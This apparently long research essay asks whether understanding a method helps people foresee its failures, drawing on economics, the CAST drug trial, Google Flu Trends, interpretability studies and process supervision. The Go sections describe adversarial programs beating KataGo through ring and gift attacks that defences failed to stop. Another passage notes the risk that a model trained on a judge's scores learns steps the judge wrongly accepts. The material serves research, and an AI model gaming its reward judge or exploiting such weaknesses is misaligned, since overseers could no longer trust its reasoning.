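
| Model | 1979 break, data to 1982 | 1979 break, data to 1987 | 1979 break, data to 1997 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
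|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

The models that theorists had designed to survive a change of policy did worse than the one they had rejected on theoretical grounds, but this result is weaker than the table suggests. The simple forward-looking model broke down only because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. It had predicted poorly even before the break, when the correlation between its predictions and actual inflation was −0.75. The version with persistent shocks did better, but from 1980 on it consistently predicted too much inflation and output. Correcting for the small sample raised the p-value of its strongest result from 0.0015 to 0.11, which most economists would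 not treat as clear evidence of a break.

The backward-looking model wasn't fully stable either. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of fixing it in advance, they found evidence of one in 1983 (p = 0.019). The evidence against the forward-looking models was still much stronger. But they rejected stability for all three models when they tested the interest-rate equation along with the others, and they found little difference between the two approaches when they tested the inflation and output equations separately.

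The backward-looking model also had an easier task than predicting the effects of a new policy. It forecast one quarter ahead, starting each time from the latest actual figures. Inflation is usually close to its level in the previous quarter, so a model that relies on this can forecast well even when its assumptions about people's expectations are wrong. An adviser predicting a new policy's effects over five years can't update the forecast each quarter, because the later figures don't exist yet.

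Later research suggests why the older approach held up. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, argues that past changes in American policy were modest and that, under plausible forward-looking theories, changes of that size would alter backward-looking equations only slightly. The critique could therefore be right and still have had little effect so far. Lubik and Surico (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated an economy in which the central bank at first responds too weakly to inflation to pin down people's expectations. When the bank began responding more strongly, a backward-looking model did break down. Later theory-based models have also had trouble. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, found that most of the supposedly fixed parameters in one of them drifted over time.

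Economists could have listed the ways the new models might fail before anyone tested them. Estrella and Fuhrer name two: the theory may be wrong about what people want and what limits them, or wrong about how they form expectations. The assumptions on both points were explicit, and critics could challenge them. But no one could tell from the list how badly the models would fail, or in which direction.

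The comparison also doesn't control for past success. Before 1979, the correlation between predicted and actual output was 0.93 for the backward-looking model and no more than 0.25 for either of the forward-looking models, which were the endorsed ones. Economists hoped that good theory would make up for this worse record after the change, but in this case the record was the better guide to how the models would perform.

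### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

After a heart attack, some patients have premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe these beats as a risk factor for sudden death and note that doctors often treated them with drugs. It seemed reasonable that if premature beats can lead to a fatal heart rhythm, a drug that suppresses them should save lives.

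The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Each patient first tried one or more drugs while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. One of the drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 (75%) of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989. Only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. Arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against both drugs for such patients, even though the drugs may suppress the premature beats.

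In this case a proxy failed, with little or no distribution shift. Doctors were already giving such drugs to patients like those in the trial, and the drugs kept suppressing premature beats as intended. They had no earlier record of saving lives that could break down in new conditions. Doctors had used the number of premature beats as a proxy for the risk of death. Patients with more premature beats do die more often, but a damaged heart could cause both, and a drug could then suppress the beats without repairing the damage.

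A statistician might still call this a shift, because the drug changes what determines the number of beats. But that change happened as soon as doctors treated anyone. Doctors didn't have to try the treatment in a new hospital or on a new kind of patient for it to fail.

CAST is nevertheless strong evidence about approval based on a mechanism. Doctors could describe one way the drugs might save lives, and they were right that the drugs suppressed premature beats. But the argument also required that the drugs have no other effect large enough to outweigh the benefit, and understanding one mechanism well could not establish that. Echt and colleagues discovered the harm by counting deaths, and even after the trial ended they could not explain the extra ones. If they had judged the treatment only by whether it made medical sense, patients would have continued to take it.

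It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen the result. The researchers counted cases in which treatment provoked new rhythm problems, so they knew this could happen. But Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the early results "especially surprising", because the patients were at only moderate risk of a fatal disturbance.

### Two merely successful methods that failed

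Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. Its developers compared 50 million common queries with official figures for visits to doctors, and kept the 45 that tracked those figures best. The estimates were accurate at first and came out before the official figures, but they missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google revised the model, but Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In February 2013 the estimates were more than twice the official figure.

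The system had partly been detecting winter, and Google also kept changing its search engine in ways that affected what people searched for. The developers had foreseen some of this, warning when they introduced the method that an unusual event, such as the recall of a popular cold remedy, could set off a false alarm.

Programs that play the board game Go have failed more dramatically. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, became far better than any human mainly by playing against itself, without anyone approving how it judges a position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program, an *adversary*, to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The adversary plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then capturing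 the whole ring, because KataGo fails to detect the danger.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 online games, according to the web page *Human games*. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally guarantee the program a win against anyone.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, suggests why the program misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. A group is safe if it has enough empty points next to it or enclosed by it. The network may count these points by following the group in every direction until it reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and judge the group much safer than it is. The developer estimates that this way of counting works in more than 99.9%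 of ordinary positions, so training hardly ever corrects it. Testers noticed this error in several programs years before anyone built an adversary to exploit it.

Knowing about the flaw hasn't been enough to remove it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add positions with rings to its training. The second was to put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was to build a program on a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the fault lay in KataGo's usual design. The table shows how often adversaries trained against these programs won. *Visits* measure how much a program searches before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64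 to play better than any human.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already met. After the training on rings, for example, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. The defences also made new attacks harder to find, and the separately trained adversary in the third row won only 4% of games when its opponent had 4,096 visits. But slightly different rings still defeated the defended programs, although people find these variations no harder to handle than the original.

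The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings, which someone who knew all about the rings would not have predicted. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents the capture. An adversary using this attack won 91% of games against KataGo when KataGo had 512 visits.

Changing the network's design may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined a transformer with the usual kind of network. On positions from 24 recorded games, the chance of a successful ring attack fell from 70% to 24%. But they didn't train a new adversary against their network, which is the test the other defences failed.

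The KataGo project began moving its main training to transformers in August 2026. It announced that the new networks are stronger and more efficient but didn't give results against ring attacks. The same month, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* that Ke Jie, a former world champion who once lost to AlphaGo, said people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing as if they didn't know the game, even after giving the program nine stones. Ke made the comment on a livestream and didn't say which versions he meant.

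### Knowing an assumption and knowing whether it holds

The credit models and the economic theories failed where their own stated assumptions failed. People who knew those assumptions could make a conditional forecast, such as "if defaults are more closely linked than this, the top tranche will lose money". To turn that into a forecast of what will actually happen, they also needed to know how likely the assumption was to be false:

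P(failure) = P(false) × P(failure if false) + P(true) × P(failure if true)

Studying a method helps people estimate how likely it is to fail if its assumption holds and if it doesn't. They can't learn from the method how likely the assumption is to be false, which may depend on house prices or on who runs the central bank. Even a little doubt about the assumption can account for most of the estimated risk. In the CDO example, the top tranche has a 0.011% chance of a loss if ρ = 0.05 and a 4.3% chance if ρ = 0.3. An analyst who is 99% sure of the lower value should put the chance of a loss at 0.01 × 4.3% + 0.99 × 0.011%, or about 0.054%, which is nearly five times the estimate of an analyst with no doubt. An analyst who is 90% sure should put it at about 0.44%, or about 40 times that estimate.

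Approval of a method often doesn't convey how doubtful its assumptions are. An investor who bought an AAA-rated tranche saw the rating, but not the default correlation it assumed or how sure the agency was of that figure. The economists who preferred forward-looking models knew the assumptions, but good reasons for adopting a theory are not evidence that people form expectations the way it requires. In both cases, experts' approval didn't prevent the failure, but someone could have used the method's assumptions to foresee how it might fail.

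The heart drugs are a harder case for anyone who relies on understanding. The doctors' reasoning depended on the drugs having no other serious effect. They could not have worked out the consequences of this assumption in advance, because that required knowing about a harm that nobody could explain even after the trial.

These five well-known failures suggest that people learn about the weak points of the two kinds of method in different ways, though they can't show which kind fails more often. Economists could read many of their models' assumptions in the equations before any policy changed. Google's developers could guess at some causes of false alarms because they understood why people search for flu remedies. People learned about the rings by testing KataGo on unusual positions, and about the gift attack only after training another program to look for ways to beat it.

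## Whether understanding a method helps people foresee its behaviour

If understanding a method doesn't help people forecast its behaviour, their approval is weak evidence of what it will do in new conditions. In a post for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that programmers trust their code because they can reason about what each function and line does. Ivan Vendrov, a reader of the post, doubted that this still works for complicated systems. He expected to learn more from a system's goal and training environment than from thousands of lines of code. He granted that a machine-learning system, like complicated code, could fail catastrophically on inputs chosen to break it, but thought a computer could probably find such inputs more easily for the machine-learning system, which would make them easier to guard against. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying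 the right outcome than improving a complicated process.

Two failures in games partly support this. Someone who knew the CoinRun agent's reward and training levels could have guessed that it might just learn to run right, but that would have been only a guess. Researchers found KataGo's gift attack through an automatic search of the kind Vendrov had in mind, but nobody could have worked out the attack from KataGo's goal of winning at Go. Finding the bad inputs also wasn't enough to guard against them, because new versions of the ring attack kept beating programs trained to resist it.

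The best reply to Vendrov is that reading a simple enough method can show what will go wrong and by how much, whereas knowing a system's goal only suggests what might. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) relied on this to design their experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They fitted a pricing formula to apartment sales on New York's Upper West Side. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot but ignored bedrooms, so it would price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with one bathroom. The researchers saw this flaw and used it to choose apartments that the model would overprice. Someone who knew only that the model minimised errors on past sales might have expected errors on unusual apartments, but wouldn't have known that extra bathrooms would cause them.

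This reply covers only methods short enough to read. The people who foresaw the failure had built the model and were looking for a way to break it. Their experiments tested whether other people could do as well.

### Seeing how a model sets a price

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 Americans online for four experiments that required no expertise. In the first, a model predicted apartment prices from either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the weight on each feature, while others saw only the predictions. A further group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the true price.

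On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, below even those who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data, but it appeared in both experiments that tested it. The result supports Vendrov's point about complexity, since people did worse when shown just eight numbers, far fewer than thousands of lines of code.

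The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The table shows how the result changed across the experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did seeing the weights make people correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
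| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The researchers think the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They also suggest that people who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed the model would account for that layout. These people expected the model to predict a lower price than it did, and having a lower figure in mind helped them resist the model's higher one. So people who are better at foreseeing a model's prediction can still be worse at noticing that it is wrong.

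Another reason may be that people who learn to think like a model also come to overlook what it leaves out. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had used the clear two-feature model started making first guesses closer to its predictions, even before seeing those predictions, perhaps because they had absorbed its weights.

In the first experiment, understanding the model also made people slightly more confident in it. They rated the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than the hidden eight-feature one. But they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment.

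These experiments involved one kind of model and very few unusual apartments, so they can't show that transparency generally hides errors. The harm also disappeared when people were warned to take the unusual layout into account. The researchers had used the same formula to find the error, so the information was useful to someone looking for mistakes.

### Explanations of larger models

Nobody can understand a large neural network by reading its weights, so researchers have developed methods for explaining its decisions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five such methods help people predict what a model will do. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than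 $50,000 a year.

In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the *counterfactual* test, students saw a case and the model's decision, then predicted its decision on an edited version of the case. They did this first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers included as many wrong decisions as right ones, so students couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer.

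Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum of features, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations. A method that shows the most similar known example raised accuracy on edited cases by 10 points, from about 63%. Both gains had margins of error of nearly 9 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so about one would probably have looked significant even if no explanation had helped.

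One failure involved a review that the model judged positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model judged it negative. LIME had given all three replaced words very small weights, so a student who trusted it would have expected no change. After students had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions were right.

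The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, the estimated difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 on the seven-point scale ranged from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve predictions. This matters for endorsement because an overseer who approves a method after reading a satisfying explanation is making much the same judgement as these students.

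Other user studies from those years had mixed results. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), people using explanations of a model trained to be easier to explain finished a task in 8.0 steps on average, compared with 11.5 for an ordinary model. But *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) found that two leading ways of explaining image classifiers were not significantly more useful than a simple display based only on the classifier's outputs.

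### Forecasting from a model's answers

People who don't understand a method can still try to predict its behaviour from its record. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They call the way people revise their expectations the *human generalization function*, and collected 18,972 examples of it across 79 kinds of task.

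For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's expectations didn't change. When they did, they changed in fairly regular ways. BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict from the text of the two questions whether people would change their expectations. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's expectations more often than right ones.

A more capable model can do worse if people use it for the wrong questions. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus may assume that it can do all mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of questions of the three kinds, it gets 67% right, while the first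 model gets 100% right because its user gives it only arithmetic.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models. They scored each answer as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the probability people assign to a correct answer, and α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. A careful user has a high α and uses the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). The table gives average scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

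| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. In one case, people who saw the larger Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong.

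The gaps in the last column are very small, though. At that level, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, so a score of 0.379 means that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance on questions it then got wrong. The figure for Alpaca is roughly 61%. The researchers also used BERT's estimates of people's expectations and tested only 500 random pairs of questions, most of which probably had little to do with each other. GPT-4 would lead the first column even if people gave every model a 62% chance on every question, because it answers more questions correctly, so its lead there doesn't show that people predicted it better. These scores are weak evidence that larger models are less predictable, and better evidence that a single answer tells people little about where any of these models will fail.

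### Testing explanations by editing prompts

An explanation of a model's behaviour should imply what would change that behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system, CHIVE, to test this on thousands of cases. It collects 30 responses from a language model to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. An AI agent then tries to explain each case by editing the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times, and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. An AI judge scores how well these experiments support the explanation.

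In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was given code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the values 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma put the range at 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. The names apparently caused the mistake, because "max" suggests an upper limit.

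Karvonen and colleagues then had AI agents read the conversation and estimate the probability that a particular edit of this kind would change the behaviour substantially. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active. The table shows how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour substantially than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

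| Forecaster | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the forecasters, and two tools made Gemini's forecasts clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when forecasters were allowed to use the tools more. Forecasters already did fairly well by reading the conversation, which is closer to Vendrov's way of predicting a system than to inspecting its parts.

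The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the cause in only 3 cases. In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming anyone, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The forecaster concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned slightly towards the right answer before using the autoencoder.

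People did benefit from sparse autoencoders in the experiment with professors and nurses, but the researchers had first estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's errors. CHIVE's forecasting agents saw which features were active but not what would happen without them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out tools that change the model's activations because using them would come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to forecast.

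Training on the results of past experiments helped much more. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 37,000 edits and a large one on about 40,000, to predict whether each edit would change the model's own behaviour. The trained models then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on new cases, including a kind of simulated conversation absent from their training. They also improved on a different task, predicting whether their answer to a question would change if a planted hint were removed. Before training, the small model almost always predicted a change. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. With hints in exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still gave many false alarms. The large model rarely gave false alarms, but it missed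 most of the hints that mattered.

This improvement didn't seem to come from special insight into themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about the small Qwen model, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The trained models' advantage over Opus was also clearest in cases where the investigation had found only a vague cause. They had learned from a record of what edits do, and such a record can apparently be useful even when nobody can state a clear mechanism.

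Karvonen and colleagues had less success when they trained the Qwen models to explain their behaviour in words. The explanations helped weak forecasters, but because they were confident, specific and often wrong, they misled strong forecasters, who did better with the conversation alone.

All the forecasters in these tests were AI agents, so the results don't show how much the tools would help people. The test cases also had causes that editing the prompt could reveal, and many involved simple mistakes. The AI company Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, uses such tools to study more serious behaviour, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable there, but they advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

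### Predicting the output and recognising the error

To foresee where a method will go wrong, people need to know both what it will do and what it ought to do:

error = method's output − correct answer

Understanding a method helps people predict what it will do. Anyone who reads the apartment formula can see that two extra bathrooms add $700,000, but it takes some knowledge of apartments to realise that they aren't worth that much in a one-bedroom home. The participants probably had that knowledge, and a simple warning was enough to make them use it. CHIVE's forecasters only had to predict the model's behaviour, not judge whether it was right.

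Understanding a method is most likely to help people predict its behaviour when they know how the output changes with each input, can keep all of those relations in mind, and are looking for cases where the result would be absurd. The researchers who designed the apartments met all three conditions. An explanation that only names plausible factors may make people more confident without improving their predictions. The students who rated explanations highly, and the agent that read about famous streamers, could not reliably tell whether what they had learned was relevant to the edited case.

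Before approving a method, an overseer can check this by forecasting what it will do in several edited cases and then running them. CHIVE investigations cost only about one or two dollars each in fees for the investigating model. But the edited cases have to resemble the conditions in which the method will later be used, which the overseer has to guess.

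## Rewarding approved reasoning steps or correct answers

Developers can't forecast and test every method a language model might use, so some try to build people's judgement into training. They call this process supervision, a name that covers three practices. A model may imitate written solutions, or it may earn reward for steps judged by either a person or another model. Imitation involves endorsement only if people wrote or approved the solutions, not if a program just checked a model's answers. When people label the steps, their approval is direct, though it covers only what the model wrote. When another model judges the steps, its judgements reflect human approval only if that model learned to judge from people.

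### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues compared training on approved reasoning with training on correct answers in 2022, when a 70-billion-parameter model still got about one in five grade-school word problems wrong. One version of their model was trained to imitate solutions people had written for about 7,100 problems. Another was given only five worked examples and the right answers to the problems. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, was trained to imitate those that reached the right answer, and then repeated the process.

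Each model again wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The researchers either took the most common answer or used a second model, a *judge*, to choose a solution. Some judges had learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. Others had learned from people who marked the first serious mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions.

| How the model learned | What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
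|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Judge trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitated human solutions | Judge trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The first two rows come unusually close to a fair test of endorsement, because the two models performed almost equally well and people had written the steps for only one of them. The model rewarded for answers reached more of its right answers by faulty reasoning. This measure is noisy, however, and the model's rate of 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one had to.

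The researchers then gave their models pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. All the models got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. If learning from human solutions helped on these problems, the benefit was too small to stand out. However, the ten-point range could easily obscure a modest advantage, and comparing final answers doesn't show which models' reasoning remained sounder.

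When the researchers let the models skip the 30% of familiar problems on which the judge was least confident, errors on the rest fell about fivefold for models that had imitated human solutions, but only threefold for the one rewarded for answers. They suggest that a judge can estimate its confidence more reliably when the steps are usually sound. Users of the models that imitated human solutions could therefore have told more reliably which answers to distrust, at least on familiar problems.

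### Judges trained on steps and on answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used far more human judgement. Workers labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. They marked a correct and reasonable step positive if it made progress and neutral if it didn't, and they marked all other steps negative. To qualify, workers had to match at least 75% of the researchers' labels on 30 trial problems. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer, because the current judge was making mistakes on those.

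These labels come close to endorsement, because workers could reject a step that was correct but unreasonable. But the researchers told workers the correct final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, so the workers' approval was not based purely on foresight.

Lightman and colleagues then compared a judge trained on these labels with one trained on final answers. For each question, each judge picked the best of 100 solutions. The questions came from recent exams that were too new to be in the model's original training data. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions that had the right answer. AP exams are university-level exams taken in American schools, and the AMC is a mathematics competition.

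| Exam | Questions | Step-trained judge | Answer-trained judge | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The answer-trained judge did slightly better than taking the most common answer on familiar MATH problems, but worse on all three AP exams. The step-trained judge did better than taking the most common answer on all three exams. This suggests that training a judge on approval of steps can help it in new conditions.

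However, the step-trained judge's better results don't show that a model trained on its scores would generalize better. The same model wrote all the solutions, and the researchers deliberately didn't train it by reinforcement learning on either judge's scores. Such training might have taught it to write steps that the judge wrongly accepted, which is a general risk with methods trained to win approval. The step-trained judge was also better on familiar problems, so its lead on the exams may reflect greater overall accuracy. Lightman and colleagues describe the change in conditions as modest.

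The two judges had also learned from different solutions. The answer-trained judge had at least ten times as many, but nobody had selected them for being hard to judge. The researchers therefore trained smaller judges on identical sets of solutions, and step labels still gave better results. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large step-trained judge provided the labels, and the smaller judges learned human approval only indirectly. The researchers tested these smaller judges only on MATH problems.

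Rewarding steps can make reasoning worse if the check is too narrow. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a program rewarded a small model for each step whose result matched a calculation in a reference solution. The model got 63.73% of familiar problems right, compared with 53.75% for a model rewarded only for answers. But in a closer review of 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the other model and 56% before either kind of training. Its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. The program could check whether a number was right but not whether the steps made sense together. A person would probably have noticed when they didn't.

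### A card game with a new rule

A well-known result seems to support rewarding correct answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a game in which a player must combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. With a 4, a 5, a 7 and a king worth 10, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 = 24.

In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of these cards. Every prompt included the current rule.

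The researchers first trained the model briefly on correct answers, then continued training two copies with equal amounts of computation. One copy kept imitating correct answers. The other earned 5 points for a correct equation and lost 1 to 3 points for various mistakes. It had up to five attempts at each hand, and a program reported what was wrong after each one. Chu and colleagues also trained models to follow walking directions through a city, using compass directions in training and words such as "left" in the test. The table gives success rates in the new conditions, measured per move in the two rows on new direction words.

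| Change after training | Before the two methods | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
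| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Imitation made the model worse in every row and reinforcement learning made it better. The improvement in the card game was small. Under the new rule, reinforcement learning added six percentage points when the model had ten attempts per hand, but only about half a point when it had one.

The navigation results also don't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers. Chu and colleagues describe their rewards as outcome-based, but the navigation model earned a point for each correct move rather than for reaching its destination, which is closer to rewarding approved steps.

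The imitating model also had little method to learn. Its examples in the card game listed the cards, their values and a correct equation, but did not show how to find the equation. The experiment is good evidence that copying correct outputs can generalize badly, but it provides little evidence about copying methods people approve of.

### Why the imitating models failed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to the prompts. The rule about face cards never changed during training, so a model could ignore it and still answer correctly. To check this, the researchers stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B got 68% right, almost the same as the 71% it scored when the prompt stated the old rule, because it was still counting face cards as 10.

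Someone who knew that the rule never varied in training could have guessed that the model would fail and which wrong values it would use. This supports Vendrov's view that knowing how a system was trained can be more useful than inspecting its parts. But the same guess would have been wrong for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 1% when graded by the old rule after the prompt stated a new one.

Lin and colleagues then changed the training data. These are Llama's success rates:

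| Training | Old rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers only, with varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Written reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Written reasoning, with varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rule taught the model to read it but didn't help much with numbers above 10, which were absent from training. Written reasoning helped with both. Imitation then did better than reinforcement learning on everything except hands of five cards. However, the researchers chose the version of each model that did best on average across these tests, which a developer facing unknown conditions couldn't do.

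Imitation caught up by copying reasoning that rewards for correct answers had helped to produce and that no person had endorsed. The reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the same game by reinforcement learning, and they kept only the solutions with correct answers.

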